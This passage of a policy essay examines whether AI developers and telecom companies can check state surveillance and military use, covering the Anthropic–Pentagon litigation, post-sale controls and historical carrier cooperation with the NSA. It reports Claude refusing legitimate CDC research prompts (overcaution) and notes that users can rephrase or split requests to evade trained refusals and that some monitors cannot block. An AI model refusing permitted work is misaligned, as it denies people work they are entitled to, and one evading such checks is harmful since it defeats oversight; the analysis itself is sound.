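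She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, that Hegseth could not order contractors into a "secondary boycott", and that the government had to give the company a hearing before acting. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim measures.

This ruling gives limited protection to a supplier that refuses. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". On her reading, the government may drop a company for keeping its limits, but may not use its power over the rest of the economy to punish the company for defending them in public.

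Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case. The worry is reasonable. According to Michael's sworn statement, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, and no commander wants to wait on that call. This justifies buying from another supplier, which Lin allowed, but it does not explain why a company that sells office software to the military should have to stop using Claude for its own accounts.

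### The appeals court: a refusal is enough

The government did better in Washington, where on 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital technology during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the 19 May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable".

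On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 act. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, reasoned that Anthropic says it builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He also reasoned that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

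Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that the company's intentions were noble but held that they were irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority rejected the argument that Anthropic cannot access an installed model, replying that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. It also accepted a "clean break" as a reasonable alternative to examining each contractor's use of Claude.

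Lin and the majority interpreted some of the same events in opposite ways. One was a refusal of a government request at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly with the agency to fix the problem. Bot Mutiny says that press reports in the case file linked the operation abroad to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, after which Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to the use.

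The majority and Lin also disagreed about speech, partly because they considered different speech. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin had considered the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiation. They did not directly conflict on the definition of a supply-chain risk. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so Anthropic is free of the designation under that law but subject to the other.

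Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the definition. The Clearinghouse summary mistakenly reports the opposite. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes her view in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A company that openly states its restrictions in a contract is not acting that way. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

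Henderson also warned in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". This is the argument that matters most for whether several developers can restrain a state. The majority's reasoning applies to every developer, since they all shape their models through training and all their models are black boxes. Any developer that keeps a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable could face the same finding.

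On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

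### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal kept the Pentagon from gaining the contractual right to use Claude for two purposes, but did not stop it from pursuing either with another company's model. Hegseth's remark about other vendors proved correct within three days.

The delay depended on what the Pentagon wanted to do. For a new project, it could turn to OpenAI almost at once and wait only for installation. A project that had to run inside a system built around Claude might have waited months. Most of the seven months, though, went to removing Claude, which still worked and which the Pentagon could use until the end. During that time, the contract was the only barrier to officials breaking the two limits.

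Refusal hurt both sides, but it hurt the company much more. The government had to defend two lawsuits, lost one of them, and put its staff and contractors through a long replacement. Anthropic estimated that the full ban, if it stood, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. These figures come from a party to the lawsuit, but even a smaller loss would have been enough to warn other suppliers. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment, and a penalty of this kind makes the next supplier less likely to refuse.

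The refusal achieved most by making the dispute public. The press reported the negotiations while they were still going on, Amodei published his reasons, and the lawsuits brought out the emails and Michael's memo. Without a refusal, the public would probably have learned much less about what the Pentagon was asking for. These disclosures showed that the Pentagon demanded broad permission and responded harshly when a company said no, but they did not reveal any misuse of AI.

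The two courts also imply different reasons for the penalty. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic mainly for speaking out, and the penalty mainly discourages suppliers from making a refusal public (q in the model). If the appeals court is right, refusing the clause was enough to bring the penalty, even if Anthropic had stayed silent.

No single case can show how often suppliers refuse, and cases where a company quietly accepts a clause or declines a contract are harder to see because they produce no lawsuit. Anthropic was also an unusual supplier. It told the Pentagon that giving up the limits would erode the purpose its founders had set it up to serve, and few contractors could say the same. The dispute took place in a country where a company can sue its own defence department and win, and the Pentagon asked for general permission, which companies and officials can debate openly.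 A state that wanted help with something criminal would have asked more discreetly. The case also can't show what the Pentagon would have done if OpenAI had refused as well.

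## What a developer controls after the sale

A company that turns down a contract knows its model won't do the work, but if it signs with conditions and hands over the model, those conditions matter only if something enforces them while officials are using it. The Pentagon used Claude Gov for about a year under Anthropic's two limits, and the company had no way to check whether officials followed them.

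### Four layers of control

The most familiar control is the usage policy, a contract term. If a customer breaks it and the company finds out, the company can object, end the contract or sue. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that an agency buying AI as ordinary commercial software normally accepts the vendor's standard policy. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were instead "other transactions", a type of contract exempt from the usual procurement rules, so every restriction in them was open to bargaining.

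Developers also train their models to decline certain requests. These refusals are part of the model's parameters, so they work on any computer, including one the developer can't access. But the model has little information beyond the text of the request, so it usually can't tell whether a bundle of messages came from foreign soldiers or a local trade union. A patient user can also rephrase a request or split it into parts that look harmless.

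Monitoring software checks requests and answers as they pass. It often relies on classifiers, smaller models that developers train to recognise particular kinds of request. A classifier can block a request or flag it for a person to read. The developer learns from this monitoring only if the flags reach it.

A developer's control after the sale depends largely on where the model runs. On the developer's own cloud, every request passes through its computers, so it can watch for abuse and cut off a customer. On a third party's cloud, the host has those powers, and the developer learns only what the host chooses to pass on. On the government's own network, the developer sees nothing unless officials let its staff in.

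### Claude Gov

Judge Lin's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what Anthropic could do once the Pentagon had its model. In the commercial version of Claude, safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's much weaker monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts.

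Anthropic's part in deployment ended once it provided the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. It could not alter the installed model or shut it down. Claude models don't receive updates like ordinary software, so to change one, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the replacement before officials approve it for use, and Anthropic only answers their feedback during that process.

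Anthropic answered the sabotage charge with evidence that it had little control after the sale. The same evidence shows that it could not enforce the limits it had set.

According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's services in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know. Identifying targets for a human commander would not have broken Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare, so this is not evidence of a breach. But if there had been a breach, Amodei probably would not have known that either.

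### What trained refusals cost

Trained refusals would have kept working on the Pentagon's network without Anthropic's help. They also block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Staff who study dangerous diseases presumably ask questions that would look alarming from an anonymous customer.

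Anthropic had not finished its fix when it told Michael the problem was "almost resolved," in an email exchange that began in December. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the outcome. But the government's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

A developer can reduce this drawback by training a separate government version that refuses less, but that version will also refuse less when an official asks for something abusive. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it.

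### OpenAI's cloud and its staff

OpenAI relied less on written terms. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI criticised other laboratories for loosening their models' safeguards and then relying mainly on usage policies. Its own models would run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of classifiers and other protections that OpenAI would run and update. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop".

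If this works as OpenAI describes, the company can block a request and see that it was made, neither of which Anthropic could do with Claude Gov. Tillipman (2026) argues that such control may constrain the Pentagon more than the contract terms Anthropic had wanted. She also sees an unresolved conflict between the contract, which allows "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safety software. OpenAI has not published the terms that would decide who prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful request. The appeals court in Washington later counted restrictions built into Claude as grounds for excluding Anthropic, which gives OpenAI a reason to be sparing with its own.

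"Cloud-only" is also a narrower restriction than it sounds. OpenAI contrasts the cloud with "edge" devices, such as a computer inside a drone, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. It does not say who owns the cloud, which matters a great deal on a classified network. A model in a data centre can help choose targets without being inside a weapon. Michael said in September that troops using Maven, the targeting and intelligence system, had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

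OpenAI's staff may be its best source of information about how the military uses its system. A contract amendment dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, lets the company place engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the military's regional commands. Their main job is to help the military use the system, so they may be slow to report the colleagues they work beside. They would still see far more than anyone at Anthropic could.

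### How much the wording adds

Critics focused on the contract language that OpenAI published on 28 February. It barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but tied this ban to existing legal authorities such as the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence collection. Such a ban still allows any surveillance that the law allows.

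The gap matters in practice because, as Tech Policy Press pointed out, military and intelligence agencies increasingly buy large sets of personal data from commercial brokers under that executive order. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought access to Americans' location data without a warrant, and that the Pentagon told a senator its lawyers had approved it.

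After a public backlash, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Michael to rework the deal and admitted that the rush had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Under the new text, which OpenAI published on 2 March, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The text adds that the Pentagon understands this to rule out "deliberate" tracking, including tracking with commercially bought data. OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

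The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was unimpressed. EFF objected that for years the government has described its mass collection of Americans' messages as incidental to spying on foreigners, and so not intentional. "Deliberate" leaves the same opening for purchased data. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would even count compiling dossiers on citizens from such data as "surveillance". (Anthropic partly funds a political group that Carson co-founded.)

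The critics are right that the first version of the contract prohibited almost nothing that was not already illegal. The revision goes further. An official who knowingly used purchased location records to track an American would now break the contract, even if Pentagon lawyers thought the practice was lawful. However, an official who ran a model over a huge dataset that happened to include Americans might not break it.

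Even a contract clause that only repeats the law has some use. Tillipman points out that OpenAI generally couldn't sue over violations of other people's constitutional rights, but it could treat the same conduct as a breach of contract and perhaps end the agreement.

OpenAI also maintains that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, even if they change later. Tillipman finds limited support for this in the published text, which gives a date for one reference, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that courts would read "lawful purposes" to mean lawful at the time of use. The difference matters because the published clause keeps the model from independently directing weapons only where law or policy "requires human control", and the Pentagon can rewrite its own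 policy.

### Google and xAI

Google reached its agreement in April. A source confirmed to Axios that it covers "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Most of the other details come from a report in The Information that Reuters could not verify. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* relays that the contract rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons when they lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Read literally, that could allow mass surveillance as long as somebody supervises it.

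Google reportedly cannot veto lawful operations and must adjust its filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google publicly defended the deal by saying it provides access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure". Running the models on its own infrastructure might let Google see some requests, but the Pentagon could still have it loosen any filter that blocked them.

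| | Claude Gov | OpenAI, as announced | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Recorded risk scores and could not block | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must adjust them on request |
| Developer's view of requests | None | Through classifiers and cleared staff | Not public |
| Where the model runs | Partner platforms and Pentagon systems | Cloud only, owner not stated | Partly on Google's infrastructure |

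Much less is known about xAI, which agreed to classified use of Grok in February, days before the Pentagon banned Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI's terms resembled Google's. Unlike OpenAI's amendment, the xAI and Google documents that The Intercept obtained have no section on oversight. This comparison is weak because The Intercept had not yet received xAI's and Google's contracts for classified networks.

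### What Congress and the public can see

On 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the agreements the Pentagon had announced with eight companies on 1 May. She complained that it had told Congress almost nothing about them, except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full text of each contract, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight a narrower clause than it had offered Anthropic. She also asked whether talks with any other companies had failed, which would reveal any refusals that had not been made public. Warren asked for a reply by 20 July, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one.

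The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. In OpenAI's amendment, the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section, which might show what the company can check.

The lawsuit did not establish which text was binding. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts. When it asked about the "minimal refusal rates" clause, a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this hours later. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft.

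Rozenshtein, who wrote *Surveillance Intermediaries*, told The Intercept in March that OpenAI could settle some of these doubts by publishing its contract. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security, had told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Even unclassified deals can be hard to find. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command that people can view only by logging in to a federal procurement site.

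Keeping a contract's terms secret weakens the contract as a check on the state. Outsiders can't tell when officials break a limit they can't read, and a competitor can't point to a rival's terms when it asks for the same ones. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every laboratory, but the other laboratories would have to see them in full to know what they were accepting.

### Who would notice misuse

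Suppose officials buy the location records of everyone who attended a demonstration and ask a model to pick out the organisers. A usage policy might forbid this, but it would not alert anyone. A model trained to refuse such requests might refuse a bluntly worded one, but the official would see the refusal and the developer would not. With Claude Gov, Anthropic would not have learned of the request whether or not the model refused.

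The developer would learn of the request only if it received its monitoring results or its own staff saw the work. OpenAI says it has both arrangements. Its classifiers could still miss the request, since a table of coordinates and code numbers looks much the same whether it describes protesters or delivery vans. An engineer working alongside the unit would be more likely to understand the table's purpose.

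Staff with clearances who notice a problem can't lawfully publish classified information, so they would have to report it to their managers, an inspector general or a congressional committee. OpenAI could then threaten to terminate the contract, which might stop or delay the project without the public learning of it.

After the sale, having several developers under contract is a weaker check than it seems. Vincent reports that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary across the Pentagon's systems, and Michael wants several models available. Once the models are installed, officials can give a sensitive task to the one whose developer can see least of its use, without asking each company and risking a refusal. The developers who can see more of how their own models are used won't know about the task.

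## Compelling and rewarding suppliers: telephone and internet companies

Frontier AI developers have supplied governments for only a few years, but American telegraph, telephone and internet companies have handed over messages and records since 1945, and investigators, courts and leakers have made much of that history public. The state always had several companies to ask. It usually wanted customers' data, which in principle only the company holding the data can supply, so a refusal should have mattered more than it does when a state wants to buy an AI model.

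### Three telegraph companies, 1945 to 1975

During the Second World War, American military intelligence received copies of international telegrams, and the Army wanted to keep receiving them in peacetime. In August 1945 its representatives visited RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union. Snider, the lawyer who investigated the affair for the Senate's Church Committee in 1975, writes in his memoir *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that ITT at first refused. After hearing that the presidents of the other two companies would cooperate if the attorney general, Tom Clark, said the operation was "not illegal", ITT agreed on the same condition. Collection began shortly afterwards without any opinion from Clark.

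The Army used one company's consent to get another's. Similarly, people in the charity experiment took the money more readily after someone before them had taken it.

The companies knew they risked prosecution. The Communications Act of 1934 barred telegraph employees from disclosing the contents of messages, and more than a year into the programme each company still let only two or three people know about it. In 1947 the companies asked the government to promise not to prosecute them. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, did so that December on the president's behalf but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next June he quietly asked the chairmen of the two judiciary committees in Congress to change the law. Neither committee sent the amendment on for a vote, so in 1949 the companies got a new promise from Forrestal's successor.

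Company witnesses swore that they had received no payment or favours in return. Louis Tordella, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, told Snider that none of them "ever got a nickel". The agency was created in 1952 and then took over the programme.

The Church Committee reported in November 1975 that RCA Global and ITT gave most of their international traffic to the NSA, while Western Union International sorted its own and passed on only the messages of certain foreign targets and everything sent to one country. The committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) estimated that NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the programme's last years.

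The NSA also searched the telegrams for the names of American citizens. From 1967 its "watch list" included people involved in protests against the Vietnam War and for civil rights, and by 1973 the list had 600 citizens' names on it. This was clearly state misuse. The companies' witnesses said they had assumed that the agency wanted only foreign intelligence, and they knew of no time when their companies had asked.

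None of the three companies exposed the programme in thirty years. Snider found it through a passing reference in an 800-page CIA compilation of past abuses, and the NSA agreed to brief him only after a leak to the *New York Times*. In the model of refusal and exposure, each extra supplier adds a chance that someone will go public. But a company that has cooperated for years has reasons to fear exposure, and customers sued the telegraph companies after the committee named them.

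Snider had argued for withholding the names because he thought publicity would discourage other companies from helping. He later saw that relations between the agencies and companies survived, with more lawyers involved and agreements in writing. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a secret court to approve surveillance of this kind inside the United States.

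### AT&T after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration bypassed that court. Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden show how unevenly companies helped. Angwin, Larson and colleagues concluded in *NSA Spying Relies on AT&T’s ‘Extreme Willingness to Help’* (ProPublica and the *New York Times*, 2015) that AT&T began turning over emails and calls within days of the programme's start in October. A second company, whose market share matches MCI's, did not start until February 2002.

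The documents use code names, but Angwin and colleagues identified AT&T as the partner in a programme called Fairview, partly because a Fairview cable was repaired on the same date as an AT&T cable after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. Several former intelligence officials confirmed the match.

The NSA spent $188.9 million in 2011 on Fairview, its programme with AT&T, twice as much as on its next-largest corporate programme, which included Verizon. AT&T's share of the $188.9 million is not public. AT&T put surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its internet hubs, far more than Verizon did, although the companies were of similar size. In 2011 AT&T began giving the NSA 1.1 billion domestic cellphone records a day.

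AT&T could also give the NSA the communications of other companies' customers. Internet carriers pass traffic across one another's networks, an arrangement called peering, and AT&T gave the agency access to the traffic that crossed its own. Verizon began providing the contents of foreign emails in transit only in March 2013, years after AT&T. The delay made little difference to the NSA, because by then AT&T alone was supplying 60 million such emails a day. A company may be the only one that stores its customers' data, but it is rarely the only one that handles their messages.

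The NSA depended on AT&T in turn. NSA staff noted that the companies often controlled the collection sites and filtered messages before forwarding them, which could cause delays when the government sent new instructions. Officials visiting AT&T had orders to be polite because the relationship was "a partnership, not a contractual relationship".

### What Qwest's refusal protected

In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA was collecting the call records of millions of Americans with help from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. Qwest, the main local telephone company in 14 western states, was the only company approached that refused, according to JURIST's *Qwest cites privacy law basis for refusing NSA access to phone data* (2006). A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, said Nacchio refused because officials did not want to use "any legal process", including the secret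 surveillance court, according to Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records*.

BellSouth denied that it had supplied call records in bulk. Verizon also denied it, but its statement left open what MCI had done before Verizon bought it that January. AT&T would neither confirm nor deny. *USA Today* later said it could not establish that BellSouth or Verizon had contracts with the NSA. The evidence against AT&T and MCI is much stronger, so Qwest may have been less isolated than it appeared in 2006.

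Nacchio also claimed that the government had punished Qwest. A jury convicted him in April 2007 of 19 counts of insider trading, after he argued in his defence that he had been optimistic about the company because he expected large secret contracts. According to CBS News, he went to NSA headquarters on 27 February 2001 to discuss a $100 million project, but officials raised another matter and he refused to go along with it. He said Qwest then lost the work. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007) described the request as one for customers' calling records, but the government redacted the subject throughout the court papers. If it was call records, the NSA was asking for them more than six months before the September 11 attacks, which were later used to justify the programme.

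The judge did not let Nacchio argue retaliation at trial. His lawyers then kept him off the witness stand, partly because they thought cross-examination was too risky, according to Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio's trial, defense and conviction*. *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* (Henson, 2007) reported that government papers unsealed that October contradicted his account. His conviction eventually stood. EFF nevertheless saw signs of an unspoken bargain in which companies that gave up records won contracts.

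There is fairly good evidence of the refusal, but the retaliation claim is not well supported, since the man alleging it was trying to explain why he had sold his shares. Such retaliation is hard to prove even when it happens, because an agency that quietly gives a contract to someone else issues no order for a court to strike down. Hegseth, by contrast, announced his ban on Anthropic, so Judge Lin could read his reasons.

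Secrecy also made Qwest's refusal almost useless as an example. For more than four years, Qwest's customers could not reward the company for refusing, and other carriers' lawyers could not cite the refusal to their own executives.

Qwest withheld some records from the NSA, mainly those of calls between its own customers. Suppose, for illustration, that it served a tenth of American telephone lines and that people called each other at random. Nine in ten of its customers' calls would then have involved another company, which could also have held a record of them. People mostly call others nearby, so Qwest protected a larger share than this, but the NSA could probably still get records of a Denver customer's calls to New York from another company. From May 2006 the secret court ordered carriers to hand over call records in bulk, and a company under such an order could no longer simply decline.

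The refusal also protected Qwest, which had less to fear from the lawsuits that followed.

### Immunity for the companies that helped

EFF sued AT&T on behalf of the company's customers in January 2006, in *Hepting v. AT&T*. The main witness was Mark Klein, the retired AT&T technician mentioned earlier, who had seen a secret room in San Francisco where the NSA had installed equipment. That July, Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case. He did not accept that a reasonable company could have believed the alleged dragnet was legal.

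While the case was on appeal, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. The Act required courts to dismiss such suits if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written request stating that the president had authorised the surveillance and that it was lawful. Judges could ask whether substantial evidence supported the certificate, but not whether the surveillance had been legal. Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar cases in June 2009, an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

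Forrestal had failed to get such protection for the telegraph companies in 1948. The new law's definition in the U.S. Code includes a company's parents, subsidiaries and successors, which mattered to Verizon as the new owner of MCI.

Supporters of immunity had a fair argument that a company can't easily check a written assurance the government gives it after an attack, and that the officials who gave the assurance should answer for any mistake. In practice nobody did, because the suit that EFF then brought against the government ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance was legal.

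The statute made cooperation less risky for suppliers. It spared AT&T a potentially enormous bill but did nothing for Qwest, which had refused to cooperate and so needed no immunity. A company lawyer who receives a legally doubtful request today can reasonably expect Congress to protect companies that comply. A company that refuses would then lose business without gaining any legal advantage over those that complied.

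### Yahoo's secret defeat

By then the government could also compel companies to cooperate. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the attorney general authorise up to a year of collection from targets abroad without individual court orders. Yahoo refused to obey the directives it received under the act, arguing that they violated the Fourth Amendment.

The dispute took place in secret. In April 2008 the surveillance court ordered Yahoo to comply. When the company sought to hold off while it appealed, the government asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and another $420 million after the next four. It began complying in May and lost its appeal in August. The appeal judges published their ruling in January 2009 with the company's name removed, and the public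 did not learn that it was Yahoo until 2013, after Snowden's leaks.

A large company's legal challenge had delayed the government by some months. When the company lost, the appellate ruling strengthened the government's position against other companies. NSA slides that Snowden leaked date Microsoft's entry into the resulting collection programme, PRISM, to September 2007, Google's to January 2009 and Apple's to October 2012. When a law applies to every company, having several companies only increases the number of orders the government has to send.

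### Section 702 and the companies it covers

The 2008 statute that granted immunity also replaced the 2007 act with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress gave the section an expiry date and set a new one at each renewal. Section 702 allows the government to compel American companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The secret court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time and does not review each target. The collection includes Americans' messages to those foreigners, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

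The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists the providers the law originally covered: telephone carriers, email and messaging services, cloud storage and processing, and any other communication provider with access to messages. One company argued that it fit none of the definitions, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court agreed in 2022, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The government blacked out the company's name when it released the court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2023), but the *New York Times* identified the company as a data centre for cloud computing, according to the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group.

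Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition. It now covers any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications, except hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. The Senate Intelligence Committee called this a technical modification in a statement in the Congressional Record (2024). The Brennan Center argued that the new wording would cover almost any American business, since nearly all have telephones, computers and wifi routers.

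Mark Warner, then the committee's chairman, promised a correction. The text in Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified* would have limited the new category to the kind of provider that had won in court, though the kind of provider was secret. Congress left the correction out of the final defence bill. In January 2026, Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that the government could still compel a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

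An AI developer that stores users' conversations would probably count as a provider under either version. The power compels companies to help collect communications, but it does not oblige a developer to supply a model for analysing them.

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, after a series of short extensions, when Democrats refused to renew it while President Trump's ally Bill Pulte was set to become acting director of national intelligence. Companies still have to comply because the court had approved a year of collection in March. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that directives under that approval stay in force, as does the companies' protection from lawsuits. The court took the same view of the expired Protect America Act in 2008, in Yahoo's case. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on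 Friday* that a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

Collection can continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Without a new law, the government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause. Supporters hope to renew the section before the new Congress meets by attaching it to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Opponents led by Senator Ron Wyden want a warrant requirement first. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

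If the lapse does end the programme, legislators will have removed in one step a duty that no company managed to escape for long.

### Apple and the company that opened the phone

Apple's 2016 case is a closer parallel to AI, because the government wanted the company to build something. After a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the FBI could not open the husband's work iPhone. His employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to the search, but the phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would switch off this protection. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their decisions.

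Apple refused publicly, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, wrote to customers that the FBI was asking for a back door. Google, Microsoft and Facebook supported Apple in court. In a separate drug case, a judge in Brooklyn ruled on 29 February that the act did not give the government this power. On 21 March, the day before the California hearing, the government asked for a postponement, and a week later it dropped the case because it had got into the phone. Senator Dianne Feinstein said the FBI had paid an outside company about $900,000.

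The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not looked very hard for a technical method before going to court. The head of one of its technical units knew of a vendor that had almost finished one, but the FBI did not ask the unit head for help until shortly before the order.

No other phone maker could unlock the phone, so the FBI paid a company that specialised in breaking into Apple's products. Apple's refusal delayed the government by less than two months and cost it a modest sum. The refusal also kept the courts from establishing that officials could force a company to write software, which mattered far more to Apple than the contents of one phone.

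### Buying the data instead

An agency may be able to get location records and browsing histories without approaching the company that first held them. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops telephone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it lets them give many of the same records to private buyers. Many phone apps fall outside the act and sell location data to brokers, whose customers include government agencies.

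In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a telephone carrier. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. Its purchases of location data came up in the debate over OpenAI's contract. The NSA acknowledged in letters published in January 2024 that it buys Americans' internet records.

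Agencies argue that it would be odd to forbid them to buy data that any advertiser or foreign government can buy, but an advertiser can't arrest anyone. In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have required a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. EPIC's *FISA Section 702* lists broader surveillance bills that the privacy group endorsed, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which also included limits on buying data. Congress instead renewed Section 702 in 2024 without those limits.

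Having many suppliers doesn't protect customers when the government buys their data through a broker. The company that collected the data never receives a government request that it could refuse or report, and each additional app gives the broker another source.

### What companies changed after 2013

Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed customers which companies were in PRISM, and several of those companies began to resist more openly. Angwin and colleagues noted that the telephone companies stayed quieter, though Verizon challenged an order for bulk call records in 2014 and lost.

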